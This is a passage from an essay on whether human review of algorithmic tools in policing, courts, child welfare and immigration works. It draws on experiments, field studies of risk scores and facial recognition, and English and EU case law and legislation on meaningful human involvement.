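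Training officials not to trust computers too much might reduce automation bias, but it won't help an official who already distrusts a risk score and is afraid to say so.

It is hard to show that a machine led an official away from a fair decision when people disagree about what a fair decision would have been. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) makes this point about the European Union's AI law, under which overseers have to protect people's rights as well as catch inaccurate outputs.

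Whether people trust an algorithm too much or too little also seems to depend on the kind of task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) note in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that most research on automation bias has studied diagnosis, such as a pilot working out what is wrong with an aircraft. Most research on the rejection of good advice, or algorithm aversion, has studied forecasts of what people will do. A face match is closer to a diagnosis and a risk score is a forecast, so officials who trust matches too much may still trust scores too little.

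### Experiments with invented decisions

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), the computer scientists Green and Chen tested how risk scores affect people's judgment. They showed 554 people recruited online short profiles of American defendants and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again before trial. People who saw a risk score made better forecasts than people who did not, but did worse than the score alone. They were also poor at judging their own accuracy and the score's. The score raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

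Their 2021 experiment, with 2,140 people, found an effect that fits none of the four behaviours. Participants decided whether to release defendants and whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a score changed how much weight they gave to risk compared with other considerations. In the loans task they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the bail task they became more sensitive to differences in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. A person can disagree with every score she sees and still start to treat risk as the main question. (Ben Green later surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022).)

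The participants in both studies were members of the public with no experience of the work. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. Participants made a decision about renewing teachers' contracts. They received a prediction about the teachers from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt the prediction.

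In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The same was true of the 904 participants in the second, but they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, a pattern called selective adherence. The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment showed neither special deference to the algorithm nor selective adherence. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

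These experiments are good evidence that people do not defer to a computer merely because it is a computer. They can't rule out that people rely too much on advice in general, since a participant who wrongly trusted both the expert and the algorithm would show no difference between them. The second experiment's result resembles the finding that Dutch police officers trusted recommendations that matched their own judgment.

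### When the advice discriminates

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct advice they knew to be discriminatory. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train programs that predicted who would do well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the people they chose performed well.

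About a third of the professionals received no advice. Another third received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow either program, but followed neither very closely. Even when a program rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, because most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the advice.

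Yet the generic program, which was discriminatory, still changed who was chosen. Professionals without advice tended to favour women, while those advised by the generic program favoured men. The generic program also increased discrimination against Italians. The fair program removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. People can therefore reject most of a program's recommendations and still adopt its bias, because small shifts in the same direction add up over thousands of decisions.

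Gaudeul and colleagues also report that professionals followed the generic program more often when it shared their preferences. Selective adherence could produce this pattern, but so could advice that influences everyone equally. For example, if one manager would choose the man 60% of the time without advice and another would choose him 40% of the time, and advice in his favour adds eight percentage points for both, the first will agree with it 68% of the time and the second 48%. The study's results fit the second explanation, since the professionals' preferences affected their choices about as much with advice as without it.

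Hiring people to do sums differs greatly from deciding whether to detain someone, and none of these professionals was acting as a public official. But they were experienced, had a financial reason to choose well, and knew about the bias. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them said they put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot be relied on to prevent discrimination.

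The fair program's mixed results also support a point the law professor Talia Gillis makes in ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*. Removing gender or race from a program can fail to reduce disparities, or even increase them, if the person using it is biased. Testing the software alone would miss this, so she argues that regulators should assess the program and the person together.

### Judges with their own priorities

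In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. The scores for nonviolent felonies were meant to keep a large share of low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but that this did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

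In the 2019 version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac measured the scores' influence by comparing defendants just either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison. These defendants were almost equally risky, so any sudden difference in their sentences probably came from the recommendation. Those just below the cut-off were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to prison to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one.

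Part of the reason was a disagreement about values. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raised the risk score, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the tool arrived, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by four percentage points relative to that of older defendants. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15.

This is some of the best evidence against premise 5. The designers had made youth count against a defendant, and the judges partly reversed that choice without any control over the formula. They could do this without knowing the tool's error rate, because they knew it scored young people as riskier and held a settled view that the law should treat them more gently. An economist who counted only reoffending would record many of these decisions as rejecting good advice.

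Discretion let judges correct one of the tool's values by protecting young defendants, but it also let them add a racial bias. In the courts where the scores had most influence, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more often lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same high scores.

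Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they already wanted to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, describes judges who selectively invoked scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive conditions. They were under pressure to get through heavy caseloads and avoid public criticism. A court's records would show that such a judge followed the tool, although the score may have affected only how the judge explained the decision.

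### Recommendations as protection

A change to bail decisions in Kentucky separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of official advice. Before June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), bail judges saw a risk score with no recommendation. Afterwards they also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off.

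McKay (2025) stresses in *Who decides?* that the predictions had not changed. The judges had learned nothing new about the defendants, so better information can't explain the change. Albright suggests instead that a recommendation gives the judge some protection if she makes a mistake. If she releases someone who then commits a crime, she can say that she followed official advice.

The judges whom Stevenson and Doleac interviewed in Virginia described the same worry. Releasing someone who reoffends can damage a judge's career, whereas nobody can show that a person she locked up would have behaved well. This normally pushes judges towards detention. A lenient recommendation pushes them the other way, so judges who follow recommendations to protect themselves can help defendants as well as harm them, depending on what the designers chose to recommend.

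Albright's evidence doesn't prove that fear of blame was the cause. Some judges may have respected the recommendation as a statement of public policy, or may have found a plain instruction easier to use than a number. An earlier version of the study also found that, among defendants with identical scores, lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants in who received lenient bail. Albright attributed this to differences in how closely judges followed the recommendations.

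### Do overrides improve bail decisions?

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges who override a risk score know something useful that the score leaves out. They studied 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. A risk-scoring tool recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

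The judges' legal task was to release most people while limiting misconduct, which the study defines as missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. A strict judge will have less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, if a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court or are rearrested, they compare her with the tool by looking at the 80 defendants it rated safest. If only 12 of those would have missed court or been rearrested, her decisions led to more misconduct than following the tool would have.

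Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. The study dealt with this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so their results show roughly how such defendants behave when released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from these judges to estimate how the tool would have done on its own.

Overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

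The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but differed in how they used information the tool left out. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the worse judges became more likely to detain other defendants who were low-risk. The two groups had similar politics and years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

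This is strong evidence that most of these judges were poor at improving on the tool's predictions. It is weaker evidence about human review in general, because the judges had little chance to gather information of their own. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and rarely asked the defendant anything. A judge who had spoken to the defendant's employer or doctor might have done better. The measure of success, arrests, is also the designers' own, and it depends partly on where police look for crime.

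### Allegheny County's faulty scores

The strongest evidence for human review comes from a mistake involving a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh. Since August 2016, the county's hotline staff have used the tool, which rates each reported family from 1 to 20, when deciding whether to investigate, or "screen in", a report. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it labels the case a mandatory screen-in, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

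For more than a year, a technical fault sometimes gave the tool wrong information, such as zero for a family's past contacts with public services. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores shown, in 11,802 reports where the worker had a real choice. Researchers could not have run this as an experiment, because no ethics board would have let them deliberately show workers wrong scores about real children.

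The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they investigated more of the families with high scores and fewer of those with low ones. When a fault made the tool show a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, they investigated almost 60% of families, compared with about 30% of other families shown the same scores. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share no matter how low the faulty score was.

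Workers seem to have made good decisions when they investigated families whose displayed risk scores were too low. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

The workers could do this because they had independent evidence. They had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in a database that still held the correct information. They had also done the job without a score before, so they knew how to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired after the tool arrived would do as well. If not, review may get worse as experienced workers leave.

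The results were worse for families whose scores were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all families labelled mandatory, and 57% of those given that label by mistake. They were therefore somewhat more sceptical of the wrong labels, and they asked supervisors to approve enough exceptions to spare many families an unnecessary visit. But before the tool existed, workers had investigated 58% of the families who would correctly have received the label, so wrongly labelled families seem to have been treated much as truly high-scoring ones used to be. Some of the 57% may have needed a visit for reasons the score missed, but the fault probably caused some needless investigations.

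The workers also corrected many of the errors the fault caused without discovering the fault. Each saw a score that didn't fit a particular family and decided accordingly. Someone would have had to compare the tool's inputs with the database across many cases to see that the inputs were wrong.

### The values in Allegheny's tool

A worker can check whether the tool has missed something in a family's past, but can't decide whether that past should count. In *The Devil is in the Details*, Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues (2023) argue that many of the Allegheny tool's technical settings are policy decisions. Some of the tool's variables record, for example, whether a person has ever been in the county jail or the public mental health system. A parent who recovered from a mental illness ten years ago can't remove the record of public treatment, and families who can afford private treatment may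 never have one.

The designers also chose how to score a family with several children. The tool scores each child's risk of removal from home and applies the mandatory label if any child scores 18 or more out of 20. The scale divides past cases into 20 equal groups, so about 15% of children will score that high. If three children's scores were unrelated, the chance of at least one reaching 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Brothers and sisters usually have similar scores, so the real figure is lower, but a large family is still more likely to get the label than a small one. The designers could reasonably defend this because more children may be at risk, but the worker sees only the result.

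Workers can sometimes offset these choices without knowing exactly what they are. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the county's decisions. They estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the screen-in rates for Black and white children. The workers reduced this gap to nine points, partly by looking at the whole situation and allowing for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

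Premise 5 is therefore too pessimistic about Allegheny. Its call workers made up much of the deficit in individual cases, so their review was more than a formality. Their success depended on the caller's information, the original records, previous experience and the power to say no. A police officer given a coloured square on a map has almost none of these. The call workers' success also doesn't justify the choices they were offsetting, since families with a less experienced worker would have borne the full effect of those choices.

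### Designing the review as well as the tool

Designers can influence an official's response by deciding which answers the tool can give and how hard it is to disagree with it. ICE, the American immigration agency, has used the Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people during deportation proceedings. The tool could originally recommend detention, recommend release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the tool in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release for anyone.

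Officers could still release people after the change, but the tool no longer recommended it, even for low-risk people in the same circumstances as those it had previously recommended releasing. According to a lawsuit by civil liberties lawyers in New York, the local ICE office released about 47% of the people the tool rated low-risk until mid-2017, and about 3% after that. The government had also become much stricter about detention, so the change to the tool may have caused only part of the fall. Either way, the officers' review did not protect people from a decision made higher up.

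In Britain, the Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration cases officials should act on. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents about it through freedom of information requests and published them in 2024. The documents indicated that officials had to give a written explanation only if they rejected a recommendation. The Home Office replied that IPIC applies rules to help prioritise work and that an official reviews every recommendation.

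Officials' reasons for overriding the tool could help designers improve it, but if each explanation takes five minutes and an official has 60 cases to finish, explaining 12 overrides takes an hour. She will save her objections for the worst mistakes. The Home Office could keep the benefit of the explanations and remove most of the pressure to agree with the tool by also asking for reasons in a random sample of the cases where officials agreed.

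From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computerised interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile they thought was wrong, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. This was reportedly because they had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and believed the process was objective. The first two reasons are compliance under pressure, and the third could lead to automation bias. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it.

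The 0.58% override rate may understate how often clerks changed the result. The profile depended partly on answers the clerk entered, so a clerk who wanted a different result could have recorded an answer differently, and that would not have counted as an override. A Spanish police officer who already has a risk level in mind could do the same when filling in VioGén's questionnaire.

### Why override rates don't measure good review

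Counting overrides is not a safe way to judge whether human review works. Agencies may be tempted to use the number as proof that it does, because overrides are easy to count, and critics are equally tempted to treat a very low number as proof that it doesn't. Suppose, for example, that a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Right recommendations reversed | Wrong decisions at the end |
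|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides rarely but well | 6 | 6 | 0 | 94 |
| Overrides often, at random | 180 | 18 | 162 | 244 |
| Overrides often, catches most errors | 180 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
| Overrides often, catches nearly all errors | 180 | 95 | 85 | 90 |

The last three reviewers all override 18% of decisions, but one makes the decisions much worse and another makes them slightly better. The reviewer who makes six overrides does nearly as well as the best of them, and better than the one who catches 80 of the 100 errors. If all errors are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

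Errors are often not equally bad. If a call worker investigates ten families with low scores and finds one child in danger, she has been wrong nine times, but many people would think the visits worthwhile. Under the decision rule from Jeffrey's work, she should investigate when the probability of danger is one in ten if missing the danger is more than nine times as bad as a needless visit. Whether her overrides count as good review therefore depends on the same value judgment that the designers made when they set the threshold.

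The override rate also depends on things other than the reviewer. She has fewer reasons to override a better tool, and more when the threshold falls in the middle of the most doubtful cases. ICE managers changed what counted as an override by removing one of the possible recommendations.

A very low override rate should still prompt questions. If Polish clerks changed one profile in 170, either the profiles were almost always right or the clerks let many mistakes through, and predictions about people are seldom that accurate. Stevenson and Doleac found that even the best model they could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. But requiring the clerks to override more often would not have helped unless they had the time and information to choose the right cases.

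Allegheny County could estimate how well its workers told wrong recommendations from right ones only because a technical fault occurred and the county let researchers study it. An agency could learn the same thing safely by giving staff old cases, some with deliberately altered scores, and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who saw the correct scores or none.

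## What the law counts as meaningful human involvement

Judges and legislators have to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as that person's own, even though override counts can't show whether human review works. Some legal rules apply only to what the official does at the end, while others also bind the people who bought the tool, set its threshold or filled its watchlist. English judges have considered both kinds of rule in two cases about live facial recognition.

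### Discretion over lists and places

South Wales Police scanned the face of Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, in December 2017 and again at a protest in March 2018. He sued the force, and the High Court dismissed his claim in 2019, partly because an officer reviewed each possible match before anyone acted on it. In August 2020, the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors*.

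One of those grounds concerned privacy. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law", so published rules must be clear enough to stop officers acting on a whim. The appeal judges found that the force's documents left individual officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. A watchlist could include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and no document gave criteria for choosing a location.

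The ruling therefore covers some choices that police make before any alert. But a force can comply by writing clear criteria, even if they aren't cautious. The judges also left the police to set the threshold, which has the most effect on how many innocent people officers stop. The High Court had held that the law did not need to fix the "sensitivity settings", and the appeal judges' objections were about lists and places.

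Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the effect on him was negligible and that scanning thousands of others did not give it more weight. But the software had never flagged him, so their reasoning is of little help in assessing the effect on people who are wrongly matched.

### Why a human check did not satisfy the equality duty

Bridges also won on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The High Court had seen no particular reason to think the software was less reliable for women or ethnic minorities, and had called the officer's check a fail-safe. *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* quotes a passage in which the High Court noted that the expert witness Anil Jain had not said whether a human check could deal with any bias.

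The appeal judges rejected this approach. Checking each match can't show a force whether its software makes more mistakes about some groups than others, and the judges pointed out that people misidentify faces too. South Wales Police had never established, through its own tests or anyone else's, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The manufacturer had kept some details confidential for commercial reasons. The judges found that understandable, but held that it did not release the force from its own duty.

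*Bridges v South Wales Police* (Goulding, 2021), a presentation by a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, concludes from the case that a public body cannot meet the duty by pointing to a lack of evidence. *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2020) treats the case as a decision about whether the government or the person affected has to do the testing. This matters in practice because a police force can commission a laboratory to measure error rates across thousands of faces, while a man whom the police stop once cannot measure them himself.

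This is the closest an English court has come to accepting the argument against relying on the officer's review. The judges held that the review could not replace an inquiry that senior officers should have made before and during the trial, but they did not call the review useless.

The duty governs how a public body makes a decision but does not dictate the outcome. The barrister James Goudie notes in *PSED* (2020) that the judges defended such duties because good processes tend to produce better decisions and because they make public bodies accountable. A force could test its software, find a bias, consider it conscientiously and keep using the software without breaching the duty. The duty would not necessarily have prevented police chiefs from restoring the lower threshold on the national database in 2024 if they gave the test results proper attention. No court has ruled on whether they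 did.

### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

The second case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, began when officers stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge in February 2024 because of a false match. According to the judgment by Holgate and Farbey (2026), the software had matched him to his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The officers doubted that they had the right man even as they questioned him. They let him go after checking police records about the brother, and a passport photograph on Thompson's phone helped to confirm his identity (Holgate and Farbey, 2026).

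Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the force adopted in September 2024. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to choose where to put the cameras. They did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. The High Court dismissed the claim in April 2026.

The policy allows cameras at crime hotspots, at certain security operations and where specific intelligence places a wanted person. A hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising, is in the top quarter for that police district. The force finds hotspots by laying a grid of hexagons over London and scoring each hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, their seriousness and the number of days on which they occurred. The claimants' expert calculated that cameras could go in 85% of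 the force's area under these rules. The judges refused to admit his reports, partly because the extent of the coverage resulted from how the force had chosen to define a hotspot, which was a policy decision that was not for the court to remake.

Officers could also use "operational experience" to identify hotspots. Holgate and Farbey accepted the force's explanation that the phrase meant the organisation's accumulated knowledge, not one officer's hunch. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that a street does not qualify as a hotspot merely because it is busy.

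In this area of law, judges treat decisions by senior managers as a protection against arbitrary decisions by front-line officers. Kotsoglou and Oswald have almost the opposite worry, that managers and vendors have decided too much before the officer is involved. Both worries can be right, because a published rule about hotspots stops a sergeant from sending the cameras wherever he likes but doesn't show that the top quarter was a better choice than the top tenth.

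The judgment also shows how little this kind of case tests the software. It records that 2.1% of alerts were false between January and 10 September 2024, and that none of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year were false. These figures are reassuring, but the judges did not have to decide who should control the threshold or what would happen if managers lowered it. On bias, they relied on a police director's statement that the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 report had found no statistically significant differences by race or gender. Nobody challenged that statement or referred the judges to the report itself, which had found a significant difference at settings below those the force used.

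Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the claimants' narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Thompson announced in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment* that he would appeal, but an appeal on the same grounds might not answer those questions either.

Before it failed, the claim led the force to admit that parts of its old policy were unclear and to pay Thompson a settlement, although the force had begun reviewing that policy in March 2024, before the claimants sued. According to Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over*, the new policy removed broad watchlist categories such as victims and people at risk of harm. However, the policy still lets the force list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime when it has specific intelligence about where they will be.

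### Can an alert supply suspicion?

Other rules do focus on the officer. An officer in England and Wales needs reasonable grounds for suspicion before stopping and searching someone under the usual powers. Code A, the official code under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, requires more than the objective basis that Kotsoglou and Oswald discussed. The officer must also genuinely suspect that she will find the item she is looking for, and a reasonable person with the same information must be able to reach the same conclusion. An arrest without a warrant also normally requires reasonable suspicion and reasonable grounds for believing that the arrest is necessary.

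The leading case is O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, which the House of Lords decided in December 1996. A constable had arrested a man after a superior officer told him at a briefing that the man had been involved in a murder. The Law Lords held that the constable could rely on what others had told him, even if it later proved wrong. But the suspicion had to be his own, and an order to arrest someone was not enough without some supporting information. The man lost his case because the judges accepted that the briefing had given the constable enough information.

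An alert, like a briefing, can be part of the basis for suspicion. Nearly all recent alerts in London have been correct, so a reasonable person who knew that record would suspect that the passer-by was the person on the watchlist. But the alert shows only who he probably is, and the grounds for arresting him have to come from the reason he is on the list. An alert that showed only the word "match" would be more like an unexplained order than a briefing.

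The Metropolitan Police is stricter than this reasoning requires. Under its policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, search or detention, although they may act first and check later if someone is uncooperative and they honestly believe they must. The policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person after assessing the images and the risks. Fussey and Murray had criticised a presumption to intervene in the early trials, and the force has since written something similar into its rules. This is lawful because an officer may speak to anyone without suspicion, but the person may not realise that he is free to leave.

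Retrospective matches are weaker grounds, because the offender may not be in the database. Reasonable suspicion is a low standard, and English courts have never fixed a probability for it, so a match might sometimes be enough. In Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire (2001), police acted on a computer record indicating that someone in a car might be armed. The Court of Appeal held that the record justified the arrest, but said that in other circumstances officers might need to inquire further before they had reasonable suspicion, as seems to have been true in Choudhury's case.

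O'Hara is also relevant to the request that Thames Valley Police made to officers in Hampshire. If the Hampshire officers arrested Choudhury on their own suspicion, whether that suspicion was reasonable depends on what they had been told, and a request from another force would not have been enough on its own. Thames Valley Police denies that the arrest was unlawful.

Under this test, judges assess an arrest on the information in the arresting officer's mind, so an error rate that nobody mentioned to her may not count against it. A force could therefore make some arrests easier to defend by telling its officers less about the software. The rule protects people from an officer who has no good reason to act, but gives them little protection when managers fail to tell her something she needs to know.

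Under Code A, forecasts are weaker grounds for a search than face matches. A high risk of reoffending within two years is no reason to think that a man has a knife in his pocket today. Officers also may not search people because of generalisations about which groups are more likely to commit crime, and a score built from age and postcode comes close to being one. A crime map has the same problem, since it gives no information about the particular person in a flagged square.

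### When following the tool becomes unlawful

English public law also prevents officials from fettering their discretion. If Parliament has given an official a choice, she can follow a general policy, but she must remain willing to make exceptions and can't let somebody else choose for her. Marion Oswald argued in *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (2018) that old rules like this one could regulate algorithmic tools, because they already govern how officials use the state's discretionary power.

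A custody officer who treated every high-risk forecast as final would break the rule, even if all the forecasts were right, but an officer who considered each case and always agreed with the forecast would not. Both would leave the same record, so a claimant would need other evidence, such as an instruction never to depart from the score. Evidence that officials must complete paperwork only when they disagree with a tool, as with the Home Office's immigration tool, would be relevant but probably not enough by itself.

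The rule against fettering discretion doesn't apply to most of the designers' choices. An officer never learns about the people who scored below the threshold, so she has no discretion over them to fetter. And if she is fully prepared to reject a weak match, it doesn't matter legally that managers chose a setting that produces hundreds of them.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators have long said that an organisation can't avoid this rule by having an employee give token approval to whatever the computer recommends, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In 2023 an appeal court in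 Amsterdam applied this idea to Uber, which had removed drivers from its app for suspected fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice looked beyond the final step of a decision. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that only the lenders made decisions.

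The Court disagreed and held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise there would be a gap in the law, because the lender could say its employee had made the decision and the agency could say the lender had. The woman would then have no right to an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score was calculated, and the lender couldn't give her one because it had never seen the calculation.

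Under SCHUFA, whether a score counts as a decision or only as advice depends on how much the person who receives it relies on it. Having a person at the end of the process, the most common defence of decision-support tools, is therefore not enough by itself to make the score advice. The organisation that made the score can also acquire legal duties because of how its customers use it.

It is less clear that the ruling applies to the police. When police process personal data for law enforcement, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so a court could reasonably interpret its similar wording in a similar way. But the directive's right of access doesn't include the GDPR's right to information about the logic of an automated decision, which was central to the gap in legal protection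 in SCHUFA. And where a force runs its own software, there may be no second organisation for it to shift responsibility to.

Even if the reasoning does apply, someone would have to decide what "drawing strongly" means for an officer. Spanish police, who nearly always keep VioGén's risk level, seem to rely on it strongly, though their own answers help determine it. Reliance on the software is much lower among London officers who reject some alerts and check identities after others.

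The Court has been more direct about passenger screening. In Ligue des droits humains (2022), it considered an EU law under which police units check airline passengers against databases and pre-set criteria. It noted that individual review had found that at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The judges required clear rules for the staff who carry out the review and reliable, non-discriminatory criteria, and they ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human involvement. They did not conclude that the review made the errors acceptable. For policing, this is probably a better precedent than SCHUFA, because the judges examined the human check and the design of the screening together.

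### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

British courts may take EU rulings made since 2020 into account but are not bound by them. Parliament has also rewritten the rules through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, under which a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act has parallel provisions for the police, and ministers can make regulations about what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

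The reference to profiling gives courts a reason to examine how much a risk score contributed to a decision. It may have little effect on face matching, because identifying someone differs from predicting what they will do. The main question is still what a person did when the decision was made, not who chose the threshold.

A police force has a strong reason to say that its officers are meaningfully involved in a decision, because the safeguards for automated decisions then don't apply, although other data protection duties do. Those safeguards normally entitle the person affected to be told about the decision, respond to it, contest it and have a human reconsider it. If the decision relies on sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, the safeguards also generally require the force to have either legal authority or the person's explicit consent.

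The ICO's guidance on AI fills in what the Act leaves open. It says reviewers should have real influence over the decision and the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the output and take other factors into account. These criteria resemble the philosophers' conditions of causal power and epistemic access. The guidance also tells organisations to think about automation bias when they design a system, so it covers some earlier choices that the statutory test does not mention. But guidance is easier to ignore than a statute. And even an officer with authority and competence can't tell from two similar photographs how often the software is wrong.

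### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on designers as well as users. Article 14 requires the providers of high-risk systems, which include many police tools, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret or disregard its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The force that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

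Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. Wrong labels misled the students in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment even after the researchers had warned them. A provider could comply by adding a warning to the training material, although meeting the wider requirement that oversight be effective ought to take more.

Providers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. This partly answers the argument's second premise, that officers are not shown a tool's uncertainties. But providers must give this information to the organisation using the system, and the force must then pass it on in a form that helps officers assess a particular alert.

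For remote biometric identification, which includes searching for faces in a crowd, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one close lookalike in five, as in the earlier example. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same lookalike only one time in 25. But both would recognise the real suspect only 64% of the time, compared with 80% for one reviewer. In practice, reviewers are likely to mistake the same faces, so the second check would prevent fewer false matches than this calculation suggests.

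The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. There are good reasons for this flexibility when a suspect is walking away from a camera, but much weaker ones when police search stored images and a second person could check the result the next morning. For those searches, the Act separately forbids police from basing any decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the software's output.

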